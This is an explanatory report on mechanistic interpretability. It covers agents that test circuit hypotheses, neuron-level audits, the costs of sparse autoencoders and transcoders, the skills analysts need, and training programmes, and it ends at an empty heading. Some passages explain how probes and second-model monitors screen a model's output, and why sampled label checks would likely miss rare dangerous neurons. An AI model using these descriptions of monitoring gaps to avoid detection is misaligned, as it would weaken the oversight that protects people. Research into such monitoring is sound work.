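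One of the finds came from the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which the model completes with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active although the text never mentions water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it already represented the river before naming it. The other find came from a prompt about an Academy Award, where the graph contained separate groups for several award categories. Both are plausible hypotheses, but confirming either would take the usual round of interventions.

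### Agents that run the experiments

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, had an agent handle the interventions as well. Their agent, HyVE, starts from a previously located circuit and examines its components one at a time. It writes and runs code to inspect a component's activations and attention, then proposes a role for it. Next it designs an intervention whose result should differ depending on whether the proposal is right. If the result contradicts the proposal, HyVE records the refuted claim and proposes another role.

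Grading such an agent requires circuits whose components have known roles. The researchers used 84 small networks that other teams had built from short programs for tasks such as counting, sorting and matching. Those teams had then retrained the networks so that their weights would resemble an ordinary model's. One network computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. Its first component marks every x, and an attention head then averages the marks. Because each network's program is available, the researchers could write down the correct role of all 163 components.

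They tried HyVE with four underlying language models.

| Underlying model | Component category correct | Quality of component description (0 to 1) | Overall task correct | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The 79% is less impressive than it sounds, because 72 of the 163 components belong to one of the five categories, and an agent that chose that category every time would score 44%. HyVE also receives example inputs and outputs, which partly reveal the overall task. A clever reader could work out "fraction of x so far" from them without looking inside the network.

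The description scores matter most to someone who wants an explanation. Two AI judges marked each description 0 for wrong, 1 for partly right or 2 for right. The researchers kept the lower mark, which makes the scores conservative, and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. The best score, 0.59, means an average mark of 1.18, a little better than partly right. Human judges who marked 68 of the descriptions mostly agreed with the AI judges.

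With the stronger models, HyVE's first hypotheses usually fitted what it had observed. Its failures came later, when it planned an incomplete test, wrote code that crashed, or ended without settling the question. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest test plans but ran code least reliably, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran it most reliably. The incomplete test is the most worrying of these failures because it is harder to notice. A crash produces an error message, but a weak test leaves a hypothesis marked as supported, and only someone who reads the plan closely will see that the hypothesis could hardly have failed the test.

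Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, using a circuit for adding three numbers that another team had published in 2025. HyVE explained eight of the ten components correctly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and six correctly and three partly correctly with GPT-5.4. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one circuit, and the answers had already been published.

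### When the agent may know the answer

Published answers are a serious problem for this kind of test. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a similar agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it repeat six circuit analyses that human researchers had already completed. One covered the GPT-2 small circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In each round, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses about a component and chose experiments to distinguish between them. It averaged about 14 tool calls per component. An AI judge compared its explanations with the published ones, and the agent appeared competitive with the experts, though its explanations rarely matched theirs completely.

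The researchers then gave the same language model a fixed batch of experimental results and asked it for explanations in a single pass. It did about as well as when it could choose its own experiments. Either choosing experiments adds little on these tasks, or comparing the explanations with published ones is too coarse a test to show the benefit.

Claude Opus 4.1 also showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one of the tasks, and it could infer others from superficial cues. For example, one task uses prompts such as "The apple is in box C, the cat is in box D", followed by a question about box C, which is enough to guess that some component looks up what is in the box. An auditor examining a new behaviour in a new model has no such hints, so scores on famous circuits probably overstate how much an agent would help. Khan and colleagues left the "Mary and John"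 circuit out of their benchmark for this reason.

Errors in the human answers can make an agent look worse than it is. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open-weight model, as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this would lose marks for disagreeing with the experts.

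Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no expert answers. It measures whether components can replace one another inside the model, as they should if an agent has correctly given them the same role. The score is cheap to run at scale, but it would not catch an agent that groups two components correctly and describes both wrongly. The researchers do not claim that it solves every problem they found.

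### Cammarata's neuron audits

Most of these tools exist because researchers came to think single neurons were too muddled to interpret. Cammarata helped establish that view, but in October 2026 he said he had been wrong. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that a network's own neurons are mostly legible and that researchers can study them directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder.

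Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, that responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2020 he and his co-authors presented it as a clear case of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. He now says it detects a V shape. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he spotted this in about five seconds, after studying the model for thousands of hours.

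Cammarata proposes replacing superposition with what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns one pattern and then related patterns that build on it. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the end points would find them unrelated. He also says that design changes since 2014 have accidentally made networks easier to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but he puts the figure at 99–100% for a network with the same size and training data and the newer design features.

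If he is right, a project could skip training a second network and set agents to work on the original neurons. Some support comes from outside his company. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and they use neurons to trace circuits. This finding is relevant to how many units an analyst has to read, but it doesn't establish how easily a person can understand each one.

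The figures that attracted the most attention came from two audits that Cammarata carried out with AI tools. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports his estimate that about 70% of neurons in a random sample of 500 from GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. In the other audit, of the larger and more recent open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he counted "poles", which treat a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

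Many readers set these figures beside the 1.7% from 2023. The three numbers measure different things.

| | 2023, GPT-2 XL | 2026, GPT-2 XL | 2026, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |
| What the researchers counted | All 307,200 neurons | 500 neurons chosen at random | Neuron poles, in a preliminary audit |
| What qualified | A short description that accounts for over half of the variation in activity | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

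The invented Texas neuron shows how much the criterion matters. It fails the 2023 test because the description "cities in Texas" accounts for 29% of the variation, but it would pass in 2026 if an auditor looked at Dallas, Houston and rodeo and concluded that the neuron is about Texas. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the work is good but makes the same complaint, that the jump from 1.7% to 90% compares results judged by different criteria.

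With 500 neurons, the margin of error on 70% is only about four percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the rise. Better tools and language models surely also explain part of it, but nobody can say how much until someone applies the same test to both.

Cammarata's colleagues have begun to run stricter tests. For *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues had agents write descriptions of neurons, then checked them in several ways, including by simulating activations from the description, the idea behind the 2023 score. They also compared neurons with random directions in the network, a useful control because a skilled describer can find a theme in anything. They conclude that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado that in rare cases responds to tornadoes instead, which a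 label based on the most common passages would miss.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look to him like mixtures. His deeper worry, the Hindustan Times reports, is that labels for individual neurons are incomplete. A neuron for pointed objects could play a part in a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks, and nobody could tell from either label. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, so labelling each neuron leaves most of the question of how they act together unanswered.

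*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, includes blunter views. Chris Potts of Stanford University described the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's internals that anyone understands at below 0.01%. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true, because a person can know what most of the parts respond to and still have very little idea what they do together.

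Cammarata and everyone who wrote the companion paper work for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability and that investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Goodfire gains if customers believe that models are readable, so replication by outsiders matters more than usual. In Cammarata's favour, he is retracting a view he became known for, and some of the models he studied are open for anyone to check.

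### The hours that move to checking

Automation saves most of the time people would otherwise spend reading passages and writing labels. For short prompts with a simple structure, it can do most of the grouping too. Agents can also draft and run experiments, but a person should read the test plan before trusting the result.

Checking an agent's work takes more skill than writing labels. A careful reader can decide whether "cities in Texas" fits a set of passages, but judging whether an intervention could have exposed a false hypothesis takes someone who has run such interventions and seen them mislead. A laboratory that replaces ten hours of labelling with two hours of checking saves time overall, but it has few people with the experience to do the checking.

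A person can't realistically check every label an agent writes. At one minute per neuron, checking the labels for GPT-2 XL, a model that was already old in 2023, would take 5,120 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. AI judges can do some of the checking, as they did for Khan and colleagues, but those judges had correct answers to compare against. No such answers exist for a new model, and a judge may well share the blind spots of the model that wrote the labels.

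Most teams will therefore check a sample. Five hundred labels take a little over eight hours and give a good estimate of how reliable the labels are on average. A sample is much worse at finding something rare. Suppose that one neuron in a thousand matters for some dangerous behaviour, which in GPT-2 XL would mean about 307 neurons. The chance that a random sample of 500 misses all of them is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

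or 61%. A sample of 3,000 lowers it to about 5% and takes 50 hours. Even that assumes that the checker would recognise a dangerous neuron on sight, and Nanda's example of the pointed objects and the socks is a reason to doubt it.

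## Computing and storage

Before a person or an agent can label features, researchers have to produce them by running the model over a large body of text, recording its activations, and training a sparse autoencoder or transcoder on those activations, usually for every layer. A few short formulas give a rough cost of a few hundred dollars for doing this once on a mid-sized model. Real projects cost far more, mostly because researchers use more text and larger dictionaries and train many versions of each dictionary.

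### From text to features

A layer's width is the number of activations it produces for each token. Saving them takes

bytes per layer = tokens × width × bytes per number

Running the model over the text takes

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Nearly all of a language model's parameters are weights. For each token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, so each weight requires two operations. This count leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is small when the texts are short.

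Training a sparse autoencoder takes

operations ≈ 6 × the autoencoder's weights × tokens

Two of the six operations produce the rebuilt copy of the activations, and the other four calculate how each weight should change to improve it. An autoencoder has one set of weights for reading the activations and another for rebuilding them, so it has about 2 × width × features weights in total.

### A worked example

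A team might run Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers of width 4,096, over one billion tokens and want 65,536 features per layer. That number of features is realistic, because *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests Qwen Scope, a published set of autoencoders with the same number per layer for a model of similar size.

At 2 bytes per number, the activations of one layer take 10⁹ × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 8.2 terabytes. Each autoencoder has 2 × 4,096 × 65,536 weights, or about 537 million. Training one takes 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, and running the model takes 1.6 × 10¹⁹.

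To convert operations into hours, the team needs to know how fast its chips run in practice. Ameisen and colleagues assume in their estimates that an H100 chip reaches half its theoretical speed, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives that transaction price for mid-October 2026 and a median advertised price of $3.53.

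| Step | One layer | All 32 layers | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model | | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations | 9 | $24 |
| Train the autoencoders | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations | 1.0 × 10²⁰ operations | 57 | $157 |
| Store the activations | 8.2 terabytes | 262 terabytes | | |

The computing costs about $180. The cloud company Nebius has charged $4.50 an hour since 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, and at that rate the computing would cost about $300. Labelling the resulting 2.1 million features at a tenth of a cent each would cost about $2,100.

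Computing has also become more expensive this year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in which H100 rental prices had risen 35% since January. H100 prices rose again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Older chips normally become cheaper to rent, so a team that expected prices to fall will have budgeted too little.

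### Store the activations or compute them again

Storage could easily be the largest expense. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 262 terabytes of activations would cost over $5,000 a month. Recomputing them by rerunning the whole model for each of the 32 layers would take about 284 H100-hours, or $780. A small team that rents everything should therefore probably recompute the activations instead of storing them.

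Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), who built the best-known public set of autoencoders, calculate in *Gemma Scope* that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They work at Google DeepMind, which has access to Google's own disks and chips, and they acknowledge that the exact numbers depend on the infrastructure. They also wanted to be able to retrain autoencoders with different settings at any time. They say that generating activations as needed makes more sense for a team that is short of disk space or knows its settings in advance.

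Disks must deliver stored activations quickly enough to keep up with training. Autoencoders are shallow networks, so they get through training data fast. One Gemma Scope autoencoder processed 4,096 tokens every 45 milliseconds, or about 91,000 per second, on eight of Google's chips. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than a gibibyte of activations per second from disk to sustain that rate. They built shared servers so that several training runs could use the same data without each reading it separately.

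A team that doesn't store activations still needs some working space to shuffle them before training. Ameisen and colleagues found that skipping this step made results significantly worse. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled about a million activations at a time, which in the worked example would take only 8 gigabytes per layer. Memory is a bigger problem if the team trains all 32 autoencoders during a single run of the model, because together they have 17 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model.

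### Why real projects cost more

The following table starts from the worked example and adds one realistic change per row, keeping the earlier changes. Most of them follow what Lieberum and colleagues did for the Gemma 2 models.

| Change | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 66 | $180 |
| 8 billion tokens instead of 1 billion | 530 | $1,450 |
| Three places in each layer instead of one | 1,450 | $4,000 |
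| 131,072 features instead of 65,536 | 2,800 | $7,700 |
| Five versions of each autoencoder | 13,800 | $38,000 |
| Chips at 25% of theoretical speed instead of 50% | 27,600 | $76,000 |

Teams have to judge how many tokens to train an autoencoder on. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B trained on only 50 million tokens. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 to 16 billion, up to 320 times as many. They also note that researchers have no agreed measure of how good an autoencoder is, so a team can't simply stop training once the result is good enough.

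Researchers train autoencoders repeatedly because nobody knows in advance which value of the penalty λ will give the most useful features. Gemma Scope has more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting the versions trained with different penalties, an average of about five versions of each.

The three places in a layer are the outputs of its attention heads and its other main component, and the running total that the layer passes on. One run of the model produces all three, so the extra resources go almost entirely to training and storage. With 8 billion tokens and 4 bytes per number, as in Gemma Scope, the activations in the example would fill 12.6 petabytes, 48 times the original amount.

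The last row is a guess about a less experienced team. Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8% of theoretical speed with one large autoencoder after careful engineering. With small autoencoders, the chips can spend longer receiving data than computing, so efficiency falls unless someone changes how the work is split among the chips.

### What the published suites took

Gemma Scope covers every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. According to Lieberum and colleagues, building it took over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, and about 20 pebibytes of storage.

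Training GPT-3 took roughly 3.1 × 10²³ operations, and a fifth of that is 6.3 × 10²², about 530 times the worked example. On H100 chips at half speed, this would take 35,000 GPU-hours, or $96,000 at the October price. Storing the data would cost another $450,000 a month at the assumed price. These figures assume rented equipment and leave out salaries, and Google's own costs were surely different.

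Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers of width 3,584. By the formulas, training an autoencoder with 131,072 features on 8 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or $69 of H100 time. Three per layer, with five versions of each, would make 630 autoencoders, which together account for about 45% of the reported figure.

Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) says the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as for the original, and training tools with over a trillion parameters in total, many times more than the largest model they describe. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) call such suites costly compared with probing.

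A new generation of models needs a new suite of autoencoders, but researchers can adapt an existing suite for a variant of the same model. For Google's instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took the autoencoders they had made for the base versions and trained them a little further on chat data.

### Linking features across layers

The attribution graphs behind the Dallas example require a cross-layer transcoder, which costs more than a set of separate autoencoders. An ordinary feature has one list of weights for reading and one for writing. A cross-layer feature needs a separate writing list for each layer it contributes to, on average about half as many as the model has layers. The total is roughly

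weights ≈ features × width × (1 + layers / 2)

In a 32-layer model, there are 17 lists per feature instead of 2, so training takes 8.5 times as many operations for the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues published estimates for two Gemma models. The last row gives an estimate for the worked example, calculated with the same method.

| Model | Features | Tokens | Operations | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
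|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 | $575 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 | $10,500 |
| Worked example | 2.1 million | 1 billion | 8.8 × 10²⁰ | 490 | $1,330 |

Each estimate covers one successful training run. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku was much larger, with 30 million features and about 16 billion training tokens. Anthropic has not published Haiku's dimensions. If they matched those of Gemma-2-9B, the run would take 32 times as many operations as the one in the table. That is 123,000 H100-hours, or about $340,000. The actual figures could be much higher or lower.

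Cross-layer transcoders may still be worth the compute they require. Ameisen and colleagues compared them with separate transcoders for each layer, using equal training compute, and the cross-layer transcoders did better on some measures and about as well on others. They need fewer features to reach the same quality, because one feature can represent a concept that persists through ten layers, where separate transcoders would need ten.

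Engineers can also avoid much of the arithmetic by skipping inactive features, since only a few hundred are active on a typical token. Ameisen and colleagues had not implemented this, but McDougall and colleagues did. In their version, the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, rather than to its square as in a simple program. But the number of weights still grows with the square of the number of layers, and they had to spread the weights over many chips. They also shortened the training by starting from autoencoders they had already trained for single layers.

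Gemma Scope 2 has full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger ones, it offers a tool that needs fewer resources and connects four selected layers. A university is unlikely to train full transcoders for much larger models on its own, given that one of the world's best-equipped laboratories stopped at 1 billion parameters in its public release.

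### Scaling to a trillion parameters

The computing and storage an autoencoder needs depend on the model's width and number of layers, both of which grow much more slowly than its number of parameters. As an invented but plausible example, suppose a model has a trillion parameters and 60 layers of width 7,000. Like many very large models, it uses only some of its parameters on each token, in this case 40 billion.

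With one billion tokens and 65,536 features per layer, the formulas give 228 H100-hours, or about $625. The model has 125 times as many parameters as the one in the worked example, but the cost is only about 3.5 times as high.

This is too optimistic, because a larger model presumably represents more concepts and so needs a larger dictionary. With a million features per layer, training the autoencoders would cost about $7,700. A cross-layer transcoder with the same number of features would have 13 trillion weights, 13 times as many as the model itself. Training it would cost about $119,000 on one billion tokens and $1.9 million on the 16 billion that Anthropic used for Haiku. Repeating the training with different settings would multiply these costs.

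A model with a trillion parameters is hard even to run. At 2 bytes per parameter, its weights take up 2 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a team would need at least 25 of them just to load the model. Keeping that many chips busy is difficult, and 50% efficiency would be a good result.

### The cost of experiments

A team that downloads a finished dictionary doesn't have to train one but still needs computing time for its experiments. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) used ready-made Gemma Scope autoencoders to study whether Gemma-2-2B plans its answers ahead. The project took about 250 hours on A40 chips, which are older and slower than the H100. Finding the relevant circuits took 10 of those hours, and changing groups of features and observing what the model then wrote took the other 240.

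Reusing someone else's dictionary can also require working out undocumented settings. The developers of Qwen Scope excluded unusually large activations but did not specify the cut-off. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* had to try three cut-offs to evaluate the autoencoders fairly.

### Probes

For many practical purposes, a probe can replace all of this. It multiplies each activation in one layer by a weight and adds up the results, so in the worked example it has 4,096 weights and takes about 8,200 operations per token. Running the model takes 16 billion operations per token, so adding a probe to a model that is already running increases the computation by about one part in two million.

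The usual alternative to monitoring a model with a probe is to have a second language model read the same text. A second model as large as the first roughly doubles the computing. Suppose a service processes a trillion tokens a month. At the speed and price used above, running the 8-billion-parameter model over them costs $24,000, and an equally large monitor costs another $24,000. The arithmetic for a probe costs about one cent. Real services are less efficient because they write text one token at a time, and engineers have to build the probe into the software that serves the model, but a probe still costs far less than a second model of that size.

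The probe and the larger monitor also work well together. If the probe flags 1% of the text and the monitor processes only that, the monitor's bill falls to about $240. The probe must then flag nearly everything that matters, since the monitor never checks the rest.

Training a probe is cheap too. Running the example model over 10,000 labelled texts of 500 tokens each takes less than three minutes on one H100 and costs about 12 cents. Collecting and checking the labels will almost certainly cost more than the computing.

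This approach uses fewer resources because it addresses a much narrower question. Someone has to decide in advance what to look for and find examples of it, whereas an autoencoder may turn up a feature nobody expected.

### Circuits in raw neurons

Analysts who want a mechanism can still avoid training a dictionary by tracing circuits in the model's own neurons, as Arora and colleagues did for Llama 3.1 8B. They calculated each neuron's influence with a backward pass, which works back through the network from the output to estimate how much each internal value contributed. The most common method averages several such passes, ten in their comparison. Their method replaces the model's curved functions with straight-line approximations and needs only one pass.

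On a standard grammar test (for example, choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents"), about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. Part of the improvement came from measuring neurons just before a layer's component mixes them together. This gave circuits about a hundred times smaller than measuring the component's output after the mixing, as earlier work had done.

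The team also repeated the Dallas example. The software found 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six categories that Arora and colleagues took from the earlier Anthropic study, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing each of the other groups also changed the model's top answer, except for the group representing the general idea of a state.

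This avoids error nodes and saves the $1,330 that a cross-layer transcoder would cost in the worked example, but it gives a person more to read. The researchers set aside more than nine-tenths of the neurons the software had found, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many for a human to interpret easily. They also relied on another project's neuron descriptions, each the best of 20 candidates. A team working on a model without such descriptions would have to pay for them.

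### Regression instead of interventions

CircuitLasso cuts the cost at a later stage, when researchers already have features and want to know how they connect. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, designed it to avoid both interventions and backward passes. It runs the model once over a set of texts and records the features. It then looks for a simple formula that predicts the features of a later layer from those of an earlier one, by minimising

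‖Z₂ − AᵀZ₁‖² + λ‖A‖₁

where Z₁ and Z₂ hold the feature activations in the earlier and later layers, and A holds the strength of every possible connection. The penalty works as it does in a sparse autoencoder and pushes most of the strengths to zero. The connections that remain form the circuit.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on 17 circuits with known answers. It averaged 3.16 errors per circuit, compared with 2.98 for the best intervention-based method, but took 16.3 seconds instead of 49.1. Most of its errors were missed connections.

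Researchers used CircuitLasso to remove gender bias from a system that predicts people's professions from short biographies. They looked for features related to gender, switched them off and retrained the final classifier. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to find candidate features, compared with 908 seconds for an intervention method, and final accuracy was 96.9% compared with 96.0%. A simpler baseline, which trained a probe on a few autoencoder features, reached 95.0%, so most of the benefit on this task was available without finding a circuit. On a much smaller model, the probe did clearly worse, with 84.0% against 94.2%.

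CircuitLasso finds features that vary together, but these don't always influence one another. In GPT-2 small, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", probably because the two often occurred in the same sentences. Yin and colleagues warn against reading the connection strengths as exact causal effects. By default, the method gives one circuit for a whole set of texts, which is less useful to an auditor investigating a single bad answer. It also needs autoencoders that are already trained.

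It saves about 13 minutes on Gemma-2-9B, worth roughly 60 cents at the H100 price. That could matter to a team that runs thousands of such searches. For a single investigation, the larger expense is the time a person spends deciding which features relate to gender, and the published running times don't include that time.

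## The skills required and the supply of people who have them

CircuitLasso finds candidate features in under two minutes, but a person still has to judge whether they are real and whether they matter. People who can do that are hard to hire. A capable programmer can learn to run interpretability experiments in two or three months, but learning to recognise a wrong result takes longer. Most people seem to learn that by working with someone who already has the skill.

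### One exercise and the ways it goes wrong

Neel Nanda sets newcomers a small exercise in *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025). The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. The learner then runs GPT-2 small on all of them and records the activations from a middle layer. Subtracting the sad average from the happy average gives a steering vector, a list of numbers that should point from sad towards happy. The learner adds this vector to the activations while GPT-2 small writes new text, and a language model rates how happy the text seems.

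Working with such lists takes linear algebra. In an older guide, Nanda and Smith list it first among the mathematics a newcomer needs, though they also think people greatly overestimate the skills required. This exercise needs only averaging and subtraction. Knowing which numbers to average is harder, because it requires understanding how the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, works. For example, the first token of a prompt often has abnormally large activations, so Nanda tells learners to leave it out.

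An invented example shows what happens to a learner who doesn't. Suppose one unit has an activation of 1,000 on the first token and 1 on every other token, whatever the mood. If the happy prompts are 10 tokens long and the sad ones 12, the unit's averages are

happy: (1,000 + 9) / 10 = 100.9

sad: (1,000 + 11) / 12 = 84.3

The difference is about 17 and comes entirely from the length of the prompts. If real differences in mood are around 1, this unit will dominate the steering vector. The code runs without an error message, so only someone who knows about the first token would suspect a problem.

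The learner also has to write code that pauses the model partway, changes its activations and lets it continue. Free libraries make this fairly easy. A typical error is to test the vector at only one strength. Nanda warns that the results vary a lot with the strength, and a change that is too weak can hide a real effect, as in the interventions on Haiku.

Designing the experiment is harder than coding it. Instead of steering, the learner could train a probe to tell happy prompts from sad ones, get a high score, and conclude that the model uses mood to choose its words. The score shows only that the information is present. Professional researchers have also had trouble with this distinction. Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019 researchers catalogued many kinds of information that probes could extract from activations, such as sentence length and syntactic categories, and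 they think the field still has to be careful about what it concludes from these results. In 2019 researchers began a similar dispute over whether a model's attention patterns explain its outputs.

Steering gives better evidence because it changes the model, but it can also mislead. If the happy prompts contain more exclamation marks, the learner may have built a vector for exclamation marks, and a language model might still rate the resulting text as happier. Repeating the experiment without exclamation marks in the prompts would help to show which vector the learner built. Nanda advises learners to turn every alternative explanation into an experiment like this one. He says he isn't sure how to teach experimental design except through experience.

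Statistics comes in when the learner has to decide whether a small rise in the ratings means anything. Nanda describes grasping at straws for a positive result as a common mistake, and it is an easy one to make without noticing. Suppose the vector does nothing, but the learner tries it at 20 combinations of layer and strength and accepts any result that passes the usual 5% test for significance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

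1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. A write-up that reports only the successful combination would look like sound work.

### Larger models and real uses

GPT-2 small fits on almost any graphics chip (GPU). A model that fills dozens of them requires an engineer who can divide it among the chips, keep them all in use and find the cause when a run fails. Newcomers tend to start too big. A reader who replied to Nanda's guide points out that inexperience nearly always adds to the cost of a large training run, and that long waits between attempts leave time for only a few experiments. Nanda also steers learners away from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token but still have to fit in memory. His curriculum prepares people for independent research and often for academic groups, but he says most industry laboratories require much stronger engineering skills because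 their researchers share a large, complicated codebase with hundreds of colleagues.

An analyst who studies a model used in medicine or lending also needs some knowledge of that field. Suppose a feature in a hospital's model responds to notes about patients who arrived by ambulance. A novice may label the feature correctly, but the hospital can't use that label until a clinician judges whether arrival by ambulance is a legitimate sign of severity or just reflects who lives near the hospital.

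Anthropic's researchers could correct the label on their addition feature by running all 10,000 sums, but a hospital can't run a model on every possible patient. Neither Nanda's guide nor the main training courses teach medicine or lending, so an organisation outside the AI industry will probably have to pair an analyst with someone from its own staff.

### Ways in and how long they take

Nanda suggests spending at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics, assuming the learner already knows some Python and machine learning. He then recommends two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, followed by more ambitious work in sprints of one or two weeks. He wants people to begin research early because some skills, such as running and reading an experiment, improve within hours, while with others, such as choosing a worthwhile problem, it takes months to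 find out whether a decision was right.

Many people take a course. ARENA, a bootcamp in London, teaches machine learning for AI safety over four or five weeks. MATS is a research fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs each fellow with an experienced mentor. Neel Nanda runs a stream within MATS that has a five-week online trial before the main programme.

| Programme | Dates in 2026 | Length | Places |
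|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's main programme | 5 January to 27 March | 12 weeks | about 8 |
| Nanda's online trial, for the following round | 2 February to 6 March | 5 weeks | about 32 |
| ARENA 8.0 | 25 May to 26 June | 5 weeks, the first optional | 26 people finished |
| MATS, summer | June to August | 12 weeks | 120 |

ARENA received 571 applications for its May course, and fewer than one applicant in 20 finished it. Only one of the five weeks covers transformers and interpretability. Participants rated their competence in interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 beforehand and 6.3 afterwards, and their confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9. These are self-assessments, and some participants reported getting only about halfway through that week's material. The participants weren't beginners. Twelve of the 26 had or were studying for a doctorate, and eight had already worked in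 AI safety. Six had jobs in the field to go to after the course, but all six had received their offers before it began.

People who can't leave work for five weeks have fewer options. One is TARA, which teaches the ARENA curriculum on Saturdays over 14 weeks in the Asia-Pacific region. A bank or hospital that wants to train an employee would probably find this format more realistic than a full-time course.

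MATS trains people further by having them produce research. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round, about 120 received offers and 108 accepted, according to MATS's unsigned analysis, *Stream–applicant matching*. Interpretability accounts for only some of these places, since MATS's *Summer 2026* also lists streams on governance, cybersecurity and several other subjects. Fellows who do well can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding. MATS also added an autumn round this year and plans to run three rounds a year.

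Applicants to Nanda's stream spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem they choose themselves. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, he reports that five of the eight people in one recent group had minimal prior experience of interpretability, and that all his recent scholars had published at a leading conference. He had picked those eight from a large field after watching them work for weeks, so these results are better evidence of what talented people can do under a good supervisor than of what an average engineer could do alone.

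A newcomer who gets in at the first attempt could finish a supervised piece of research in about nine months. The basics and the practice projects take about two months, and in the round that began in August 2025, seven months passed between the application deadline and the end of the main programme. With an extension, the total is between 15 and 21 months. Most applicants don't get in, and many of those who do weren't newcomers when they applied.

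### How many people there are

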